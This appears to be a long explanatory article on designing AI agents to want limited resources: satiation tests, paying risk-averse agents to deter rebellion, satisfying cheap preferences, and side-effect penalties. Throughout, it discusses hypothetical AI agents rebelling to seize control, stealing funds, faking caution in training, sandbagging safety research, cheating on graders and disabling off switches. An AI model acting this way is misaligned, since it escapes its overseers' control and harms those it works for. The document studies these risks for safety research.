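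*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes tests that could separate some of these explanations. One planned test shortens or removes the model's history. The current quantities are enough to choose the best action in BioBlue's tasks, so a competent model should perform just as well without the history. If the overconsumption disappears, imitation was probably the cause. If a model with no history still adds to a quantity that is 300 above its target, something else is wrong. Other planned tests repeat the instructions during the run or insert a runaway episode into the history of a model that has behaved well.

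BioBlue tested two models from 2024 that are much weaker than current ones, so a company can use its results to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how often its present agent would overrun a target. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from late 2026.

### Retry loops

An agent can also repeat an action because the action keeps failing. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 large computational biology tasks, which averaged 695 turns and 6.8 hours per attempt, and used another language model to label what went wrong. Repetitive retry loops were 2.2 times as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts, and none of the 65 best attempts had one.

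Failed software set-ups and incomplete data were also more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. Many loops therefore plausibly happened because something was broken and the agent kept trying the same thing. The loops may have lowered the scores, or the same fault may have caused both the loop and the low score, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

Satiation wouldn't stop an agent from repeating an action that keeps failing. If the agent needs a working server and every attempt to start one fails, the need stays unmet and the next attempt looks as valuable as the last. A company can instead limit how often the agent may repeat a failed command without changing anything, and then require it to report the problem. If failed attempts cost money, the company still needs a cumulative limit, since an agent could rent 500 servers while trying to get one to work.

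### Testing an agent before relying on satiation

A company that has trained its agent to stop at 25 servers should test it in runs that continue long after it has enough servers. A 30-step test of GPT-4o mini would have missed the failure that began after 40 steps in one run, and would have ended just before the acceleration in the run that reached 10,978. The test should also give the agent a second objective, such as keeping enough storage free, because the models in BioBlue did well with one target and badly with two.

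Ten runs are too few to detect an occasional failure. If an agent overruns its target in 5% of runs, ten runs have a 60% chance of showing no overrun. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence requires 59 runs without a failure.

For each run, the company should record the largest number of servers beyond the target and when the excess began. Pihlakas and colleagues warn that averages hide failures, because runs go wrong at different times and in different directions. If one run ends with 1,076 units of the first resource and 154 of the second, and another ends with the amounts reversed, the average is a perfectly balanced 615 of each. Pihlakas proposes a detector that flags any run in which the model over-pursues one objective for more than a set number of steps in a row.

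The company should also compare how often an agent repeats an action per step with the rate for a random agent, and check whether the repetition stops once the target is met. Metoyer's rule of five repeats misclassified aimless agents as exploitative, and even a random agent would have pressed the button 91 times in a long episode.

Next, the company should give the agent an easy way to make its objective look satisfied, in a test environment where it can't do real damage. For example, the company could let the agent edit the recorded server count. It would then check how many servers there really are and whether the job gets done. Repeating the test with different penalties for editing would show how large a penalty the agent needs, at least for that method of cheating.

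The company also needs a version of the agent trained without the satiable term. Otherwise it can't tell whether satiation made the agent stop or the agent would have stopped anyway. A third version that gets a single reward for reaching the target would show whether the falling reward has any effect beyond that of a one-time reward.

Finally, the company should change the target to catch an agent that rents 25 servers out of habit. With targets of 5 and 60, such an agent will rent 20 too many in one test and 35 too few in the other.

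## Giving an agent diminishing returns in money and computing power

A set point of 25 servers suits one job, but an agent with another goal may gather money or computing power for reasons its developers never learn. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought in June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed a more general remedy, which is to train agents to have diminishing returns in resources, whatever the agents would spend them on. Such an agent is risk-averse and prefers a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, although the flip pays $50 on average.

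Thornley and MacAskill worry that an AI system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips, and rebel, which means trying to escape human control and seize whatever it can. If it pursued the goal openly, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money, subject to some vetting. But an agent that values every dollar equally, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would refuse any offer below half the universe. An agent with diminishing returns, which values each extra dollar less than the last, would accept a smaller offer.

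Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the exponential curve from the server example with money in place of servers:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α at 0.01, the first $100 is worth 0.63 and the next $100 adds 0.23. All the money beyond $500 adds less than 0.01, and the total value never exceeds 1.

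### Why $394 can outweigh unlimited wealth

Suppose the agent gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it unlimited wealth, worth 1, and failure would leave it with $0, worth 0, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Its developers offer x dollars for cooperating, but the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

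This rearranges to e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, or x > 100 × ln 51, which is just over $393. Forethought gives about $394. The size of the prize for rebelling doesn't matter, because the agent already values it at the maximum of 1.

More generally, if the agent expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln[p / (p − q)]

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Smallest sufficient payment (α = 0.01) |
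|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | $22 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 60% | 50% | $180 |
| 95% | 90% | $295 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50% | 50% | no payment is enough |

An agent that discounts future money at 10% a year values $394 now about as much as 10¢ a day forever. Forethought suggests paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more, partly in case developers misjudge how cautious the agent is and partly because future AI systems may have moral claims. It also recommends paying every running copy of a system separately, since one copy may not care about money paid to another.

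### When no payment is large enough

The formula has no solution unless p is greater than q, so an agent that is 99.9% sure of winning would have to be even surer of being paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may rebel anyway, but replies that less powerful systems will come first, perhaps including the same system at an earlier point in training. Those systems couldn't rule out that an apparent chance to escape was a test. Developers could pay them to reveal unintended goals or to do safety research, and use the results to align their successors. This reply is reasonable, but it means the proposal gives developers more time, which helps only if they use it well.

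An agent may also doubt that anyone will pay. Developers control most of what it reads, and both developers and users are likely to send it fake offers. If the money is due in several years, society may change so much before then that nobody honours the debt. Forethought proposes that companies actually pay, keep at least one channel free of fake offers, and perhaps set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Small payments help because the agent can see that they cost the company little, and the company can build a long record of making them.

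Trust also matters if an outsider tries to hire the agent. If the agent thinks the outsider has a 50% chance of paying and its developers have a 51% chance, it takes the developers' $394 even if the outsider offers the universe. For the same reason, an outsider the agent trusts more than its developers can hire it away from them.

### Why repeated gambles do not change the agent's mind

Choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, so a reflective agent might find reasons to abandon this preference. The best-known argument appeals to the long run. Suppose the agent faces the choice between $40 and the coin flip a hundred times. Taking the $40 every time brings $4,000, while flipping every time brings $5,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending up below $4,000. Many risk-averse agents would refuse one flip but accept a hundred, so an agent that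 expects a long series may start to gamble.

A CARA agent does not. Maximising its utility is the same as making the expected value of e^(−αw) as small as possible, and for independent gambles X₁ to Xₙ that quantity is a product:

E[e^(−α(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[e^(−αX₁)] × … × E[e^(−αXₙ)]

One coin flip gives 0.684 and a sure $40 gives 0.670, and lower is better. For a hundred flips or a sure $4,000, each number is raised to the hundredth power, so the sure money still gives the lower result. The agent values one flip the same as a sure $38 and a hundred flips the same as a sure $3,799, so it takes the $4,000. The same calculation applies to a hundred copies of the agent that each face one flip.

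The agent's existing wealth also has no effect on its choices. If it already has w₀ dollars, every option's score is multiplied by e^(−αw₀), which leaves their order unchanged. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts more gambles as it gets richer, but a CARA agent with a million dollars refuses the same gambles as one with ten dollars.

Forethought adds that CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the agent with a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it poorer. A CARA agent also has no reason to turn itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong's satisficer might, since it already maximises its own utility. These are good reasons to think a perfect CARA agent would keep its preferences. A trained system would only approximate them, and Forethought concedes that the same arguments could then apply to it. It answers that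 the agent couldn't fix this by changing its preferences, because the problem comes from limited computing power. The agent might still abandon the preference without having found any inconsistency in it.

### One theft and twenty-four thefts

Forethought warns that if developers make α very large to guard against rebellion, the overcautious agent would turn to petty theft. Suppose the agent can either cooperate, with a 51% chance of receiving $394, or try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, the expected utility is 0.09 for stealing and 0.50 for cooperating, so it cooperates. With α at 0.1, the figures are 0.63 and 0.51, so it steals.

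An agent that can steal $10 once can often do it again. Forethought considers only a single theft, and the figures for a series below are a separate calculation that keeps its α of 0.01, its payment and its odds. Suppose the agent loses everything, including what it stole earlier, the first time someone catches it. A series of n thefts is then worth

0.99^n × (1 − e^(−0.1n))

| Thefts | Chance that nobody catches the agent | Value of the stolen money | Value of the series |
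|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 79% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Eight thefts are already worth more to the agent than cooperating, and 24 are worth the most. This is consistent with the result about repeated gambles, because the comparisons are different. That result compares 24 thefts with 24 separate deals, while here the agent compares 24 thefts with a single deal.

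Diminishing returns limit the damage. Once an agent has stolen about $240, another $10 is worth too little to risk losing the rest, so it stops. The limit applies to each agent separately, so 10,000 agents that each steal $240 take $2.4 million.

Offering more money would not make the agent cooperate again. If it thinks there is a 51% chance of payment, cooperating can never be worth more than 0.51. Greater trust would work, since the agent prefers the $394 to the best series once its confidence in payment exceeds about 73%. Better detection would also work. If each theft had a 3% chance of discovery instead of 1%, the best series would be worth 0.49.

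The calculation assumes that an agent must choose between stealing and getting paid. An agent that can steal and still get paid unless it is caught is more tempted to steal. One theft then raises the value of its position from 0.50 to 0.54, and it prefers to steal nothing only if it is more than about 92% confident of being paid. A company that relies on CARA would therefore still need a cumulative limit on small transfers.

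### Whose money, and how much fear of loss

The agent is cautious only with its own resources. In the server job, the company pays the bill, so a CARA agent has no direct reason to stop at 25 servers. Forethought sees an advantage in this separation. Hedge funds use pay to get traders who are cautious with their own money to take more risk with the fund's. A company could likewise pay the agent for finishing the job and deduct something for each needless server.

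Diminishing returns don't necessarily make an agent work less as it gets richer. The agent's utility curve describes which gambles it prefers. People often work less for an extra dollar as they get richer because they find effort unpleasant, and Forethought expects that developers can avoid training this aversion into an agent.

Losses are a more serious problem. CARA utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, and it falls faster and faster as losses grow. With α at 0.01, an agent would pay about $177 to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. An agent this averse to rare losses has a strong reason to check its work again and again, which is the behaviour Bostrom predicted for the agent with 32 paperclips.

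Forethought acknowledges that such an agent might disobey any instruction that seemed to raise the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse future. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare. It prefers agents that follow instructions within fixed rules, because such agents would treat a flagrant breach of those rules as the catastrophe to avoid.

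A much smaller α makes the agent less risk-averse in everyday decisions. At 0.000001, it is nearly risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, and would trade a sure $1,000 for a 50% chance of $2,001. But the payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises from $394 to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. That may still be affordable if the agent's daily work is worth far more.

### Training with real payments

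Developers could describe the desired caution in the documents they use to shape a model's behaviour, or train the model on answers to hypothetical choices. Forethought also suggests real lotteries, in which the agent chooses between, say, $4 and an even chance of $10, and then spends its winnings. Real prizes matter because a capable agent may recognise fake ones. Invented points would cost less, but an agent could learn to be cautious about points and still value every extra dollar equally as a means to making paperclips.

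Lotteries take time away from other training and need known odds. Forethought's more ambitious method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, leaves the ordinary rewards alone and pays the agent whenever it earns one, so that its utility from money rises in step with its reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent that already has A dollars and earns a reward r receives

P = −(1/α) × ln(1 − βr × e^(αA))

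where β is the amount of utility that one unit of reward should bring. Suppose α is 0.01, β is 0.1, and the agent starts with nothing and earns one unit of reward at a time. The first unit brings $10.54, the fifth $18.23 and the ninth $69.31. Each payment is larger than the last because money is worth less to the agent as it gets richer. No finite sum is large enough for the tenth, so developers have to cap the rewards or choose a smaller β.

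With these payments, any change in behaviour that raises the expected reward also raises the expected CARA utility. But an agent that ignored the money and pursued only reward would learn to behave in the same way, so good results in training would not show that the agent valued money according to the curve, or at all. To find out, developers would have to offer it choices where pursuing reward and pursuing money would lead to different actions.

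### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can afford to train only on small sums and cannot safely stage a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained the model on choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices between a better chance of a modest sum (scored as "Cooperate") and a smaller chance of a vast one. The largest prizes were so much larger than the world economy that they instructed the model in the prompt to read them as quantities of resources.

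| Training method | How it works | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | As above, with some questions where the best options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers shift the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

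The rise from 2% to 70% is impressive because the stakes in training and testing differed by 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a separate model to score answers, and it rated risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the right answer is easier than producing it, but a scorer like this could help in training other models.

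Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. Repeated choices make this problem worse, because a model that takes the risky option 30% of the time has a 97% chance of taking it at least once in ten independent choices. The test also uses one question at a time, whereas the models in *BioBlue* often started well and went wrong only later in a run.

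All the money was also imaginary. An agent that already wanted enormous wealth, and knew it was in training, could give cautious answers until its release. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, but hopes that developers can instil caution before an agent understands its situation well enough to pretend. It also points out that developers don't need to be exact, since many values of α would work, even if the agent's other goals were wrong.

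### Training a cautious character

Training a model on a thousand gambles may teach it only how to answer questions about gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described a cautious character and trained models to behave like it. Thornley is also a co-author of this paper. The description, which they call a constitution, consists of 8 to 13 first-person statements, including the CARA formula with α set to 0.01. The agent it describes is "risk-averse, not timid", accepts clearly good bets, and follows users' preferences when handling their money.

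During training, the model wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored each word by how likely the copy was to write it. Training moved the model towards the copy's choices over 500 steps. None of the situations included a menu of numbered gambles like those in the test.

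Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the constitution and trained four models on each. They also trained the models with three of Zhang's methods for comparison. The table shows how often the models chose the cautious option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | Best of twelve constitutions | Same constitution in the prompt, no training | Best of Zhang's methods |
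|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

Character training worked very well on the Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because each of its figures is the best of twelve runs, while Zhang's methods had one run each. However, the 69% for Qwen3.5-9B leaves out a fair number of answers that the scoring program could not read.

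Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions by placing the choice in a longer document, asking the model to act through a software tool, putting the odds into words, or having it divide a budget. This reversed the pattern on the Qwen models, where the best character-trained models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for Zhang's methods. On the Gemma models, the best of Zhang's methods did better than character training, with 85% against 77% on the smaller model and 83% against 75% on the larger.

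Different instructions may explain part of Qwen3.8-27B's jump from 39% to 95%. The original test told models to think briefly and return only the label of their choice, while the constitution tells them to write out the whole calculation. The new questions did not include the instruction to be brief, and the Qwen models often used thousands of tokens (pieces of text) when dividing a budget. This can't be the full explanation, because the untrained models with the constitution in their prompt did well on the original test despite the instruction to be brief.

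Constitutions written as statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than those written as procedures beginning with "Whenever". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens, then improved sharply.

### Blanket caution and other side effects

The 91% for Gemma-4-31B comes from three sets in which the only alternative to the cautious option was the reckless one, so a model that always chose the cautious option would have scored 100%. Dhoot and colleagues also wrote 64 questions where the favourable gamble was the right choice, and the best character-trained version of Gemma-4-31B got all of them wrong. When it had to divide a budget, it typically put nothing into the gamble, and it answered without calculating. The untrained model with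 the same constitution in its prompt got all 64 right, so the constitution itself did not cause the errors.

Other questions offered a choice between a sensible bet and an overcautious alternative. Gemma-4-31B took the sensible bet 82% of the time before training and 62–78% afterwards, depending on the constitution. According to Forethought, this kind of overcaution leads an agent to prefer petty theft to a deal.

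The caution carried over well to computing power in the Gemma models. The same version of Gemma-4-31B rose from 23% to 81% on gambles over hours of processor time. It stayed at 15% on gambles over lives saved and rose only from 21% to 26% on gambles with a user's money. The last result may be a success, since under the constitution the model should be cautious only with its own resources.

All four models also became more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. The average share of such answers rose from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B, from 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the models on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral museum. This training produced about half of the rise in the Qwen models but almost none in the Gemma models, so learning about risk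 seems to have caused most of the change only in the Gemma models.

Impatience would make some deals more expensive. Forethought suggests delaying payment for safety research until someone can judge the work. An agent that discounts money at 10% a year would want about $633 in five years instead of $394 now, and one that discounts it at 30% a year would want about $1,460.

Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, and answers about seeking power shifted only modestly. But extra caution has drawbacks. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness already makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score went with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk, and the added caution also affected the models' economic forecasts. A developer who trains for CARA should therefore measure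 a model's caution before training and check afterwards that it still accepts good bets.

### Satisfying what an agent already wants

Developers could find out which of an agent's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, and satisfy them instead of trying to change them. Alex Mallen argued for this in March 2026, in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The main example is an agent with a preference for high scores from whatever grades its work. Such an agent has a reason to cheat, or to disable the program that monitors it, if that would get it a high score. Developers could promise it a high score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They give up almost nothing by awarding the score, because they don't have to use it to update the model they actually run.

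Developers have to work out how large the payment must be. They take a real task and fix a neutral outcome, such as an average score, for an agent that they catch misbehaving. They then choose a fraction, for example 0.99, and look for a payment S such that the agent is indifferent between two offers:

- S for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

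If the neutral outcome counts as 0 and the outcome the agent wants most counts as 1, S is worth 0.99. An agent that receives S for cooperating can gain at most another 0.01 by subverting its developers, and loses 0.99 if they catch it. These wants give it no reason to rebel unless its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will give it S. If it is only 80% confident, any chance of success above 79.2% gives it a reason to rebel, so this proposal, like CARA, depends on the agent trusting its developers.

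The developers repeat the experiment on different kinds of task and use the results to set payments for similar work. This works only if the agent's wants are separate for each task, so that a high score today does not reduce its interest in a high score tomorrow. The method doesn't suit an agent that wants developers to store its weights permanently, since they can do that only once. An agent that wants as many payments as possible would have a reason to split one task into fifty, or to start helpers that also collect payments.

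The agent also has to reveal what it wants. Mallen tried a version of the offer on Claude 4.6 Opus, which generally denied having preferences of its own and in one conversation reluctantly accepted a donation to charity. Two published conversations are too few to tell whether Claude had no such preferences or thought it should not admit to them. The choice is also artificial because the experimenter states the odds. An agent that responds sensibly to a stated 99% chance may still overestimate its own chance of taking over.

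A satisfied agent may work less hard. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent whose code has failed the tests for the tenth time. The agent keeps trying because it wants the reward, and it might give up sooner if the reward were guaranteed. Metoyer's agents had a related problem, relieving their needs in easy ways and seldom solving the puzzle. A bonus for good work could restore the incentive. Further training might also help, though that training could leave the agent wanting more than the agreed payment.

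For work that nobody can check well, satisfying the agent might instead improve the results. If an otherwise helpful agent cheats mainly because it wants a high score, guaranteeing that score removes the reason to cheat, and the agent then acts mainly on its wish to help. The same change is dangerous if the agent has a worse motive. Suppose 90% of an agent's motivation comes from wants that are easy to satisfy and the other 10% from a wish for lasting power. Once the developers have satisfied the easy wants, almost everything the agent still has to gain comes from seeking power.

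Such an agent would still be more careful than one that had wanted only power from the start, because it could lose its payments if someone caught it. But it might do poor safety research on purpose, since it would no longer lose anything by scoring badly. Developers would therefore need good evidence that the agent has no ambitious wants before they satisfy its modest ones, and this is harder to establish than what it will accept as payment.

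## Measuring and penalising side effects

A budget or a set point covers only what somebody thought to name, such as servers, dollars or paperclips. An agent that stays within its 25 servers can still delete another team's backups to make room for its own files. An impact penalty is meant to cover such harms too, by subtracting from the agent's reward whenever it makes a large change to the world.

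### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r(s_t, a_t) − λ × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state of the world after the action, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d is a number for how much the two states differ. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of change, whereas under an average budget it was the penalty for using a server.

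A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose one agent can save a little time by knocking over a vase instead of walking around it, and another has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also forbid breaking eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty exceeds the small gain from the shortcut but not the reward for the omelette.

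### The reduced-impact agent

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked out an early version of this idea in 2017. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the designer chooses billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates each fact for the world with the AI and the world without it, and it must keep the two sets of estimates close together. Naiff and Goel suggest using the largest difference as the measure:

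d = E[max |φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′)|]

where φ_i is the value of the i-th fact. With this choice, an agent that shifts a thousand facts a little pays no more than an agent that shifts one of them by the same amount.

The facts used to measure impact have to be detailed enough to change when the AI causes harm, but coarse enough to stay the same when it does nothing important. The physical size of an effect is a poor guide to its importance. In an example of Armstrong's that Naiff and Goel repeat, an AI notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial effect in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

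Arbital describes another problem that Armstrong noticed. Suppose two agents share a job, and either would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each agent measures its impact by comparing the world with how it would be without its own work. Since the other agent would do the job anyway, each measures almost no impact. A company that keeps a backup agent for its server job could therefore cancel most of the penalty on both agents.

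### Which world to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline causes problems when something other than the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on a small grid modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves one square per step towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt makes the trip neither faster nor slower. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent that must preserve the starting state has a reason to stop the customer from eating it. Researchers call this interference. In the server job, the agent would have a reason to delete a server that a colleague had just started for another project.

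A designer can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But with this baseline the agent may undo its own success, which researchers call offsetting. In a second grid, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Arbital describes a much worse hypothetical case, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths at its previous level.

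*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the agent is comparing its next action with doing nothing, and the vase breaks in both cases. Designers therefore simulate what happens further ahead after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the outcomes.

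Krakovna and colleagues tried all three baselines with several measures of change:

| Baseline | Sushi: does the agent leave the dish alone? | Vase: does the agent keep the vase safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No, with two of the three measures | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | No, in five of eight variants |
| Inaction at each step | Yes | Yes |

Each agent received a score from 0, for the unwanted behaviour, to 1, for the best behaviour. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid, much better than agents whose penalty used an unsuitable baseline, which scored 0 on both.

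For each design, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. The failures are convincing because none of the eight strengths fixed them, but the successes are less convincing because the designer of a real agent would not have this score to help choose a strength.

### How to measure the change

One way to measure side effects is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a deterministic environment, it equals γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, or zero if y cannot be reached from x. The unreachability of the baseline state s′ from the current state s is then 1 − R(s; s′).

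This measure gives every irreversible change the same penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem on a third grid, where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside and can push it back later, but will then be standing on the other side of it. The exact starting state is out of reach on both routes, so both get the maximum penalty. The agent took the short route with all three baselines. With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed the sushi test because the penalty was again at its maximum whatever the agent did.

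Krakovna and colleagues' alternative is relative reachability, which measures how much access the agent has lost to all possible states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum includes every state x in S, the set of possible states. A state that is easier to reach than before adds nothing to the sum.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies N auxiliary goals, and V_i(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued goal i. The agent doesn't actually pursue these goals. It pays a penalty for any change in its ability to do so:

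d_AU(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

In their first paper, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards if it does nothing, instead of by N, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards' units.

For example, suppose a vase can be on the table, on the shelf or in pieces. The agent can move it between table and shelf in one step, or break it in one step from either place. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the vase stays on the table if the agent does nothing. From the table, the reachabilities of table, shelf and pieces are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From the shelf, they are 0.9, 1 and 0.9. Once the vase is in pieces, they are 0, 0 and 1.

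If the agent moves the vase to the shelf, the table becomes slightly harder to reach, so the relative reachability penalty is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3. If the agent breaks the vase, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3. Suppose AUP has three auxiliary goals, one for each state, and each gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches its state. AUP's sums also count the states that became easier to reach.

| Action | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
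|---|---|---|---|
| Move the vase | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Break the vase | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Relative reachability and AUP both penalise breaking the vase far more than moving it, and both led the agent to take the safe route around the box.

### Losses only, or gains as well

Relative reachability and AUP differ more when an agent gains something. Suppose an agent with 20 servers rents another 10,000 at once. It can return them, so hardly any state is harder to reach, and the relative reachability penalty is almost zero. AUP penalises the increase in the agent's abilities. If one auxiliary goal is to solve a puzzle, and the extra servers raise the chance of solving it from 30% to 90%, that goal alone adds 0.6 to the sum. A designer who wants to discourage hoarding therefore needs a measure that penalises gains.

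If somebody is about to switch an agent off, disabling the off switch leaves the agent able to do more than if it did nothing. A measure that counts only losses of ability doesn't penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, when the baseline was inaction from the start, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it also counted gains. They also warn that penalising gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

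Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five grid tests. The agent must avoid trapping a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP with stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
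| AUP with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP with inaction from the start | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP without looking ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The version of relative reachability in the table counted only losses of reachability, and its baseline was inaction from the start. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about relative reachability itself.

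An agent that doesn't look ahead fails because of the delayed-effects problem. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can stay on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though never disabling it would reduce the value from 250 to almost nothing. Simulating several idle steps corrects this, because by then the agent has been turned off in the world where it did nothing. The agents in the test needed a perfect model of the grid to run these simulations.

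The auxiliary goals in these tests were random. Turner and colleagues argue that damage tends to affect many goals at once, so protecting random goals often protects the goal the designer had in mind. For example, spilled paint makes every task on a factory floor harder. Five random goals were enough on the box grid, but the grids contained little besides objects that mattered to the test.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

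*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that inaction isn't always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had also noticed that if the car is going to crash by default, the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in it.

Some offsetting is also useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

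The server job has the same structure. When the agent rents a server, the simulation treats it as never being returned. After the job, doing nothing leaves all 20 servers running, and AUP penalises the agent for changing that by returning them. The agent would therefore leave them running unless the task reward for returning them outweighed the penalty. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the agent would have a reason to return the servers, but also to delete the finished results.

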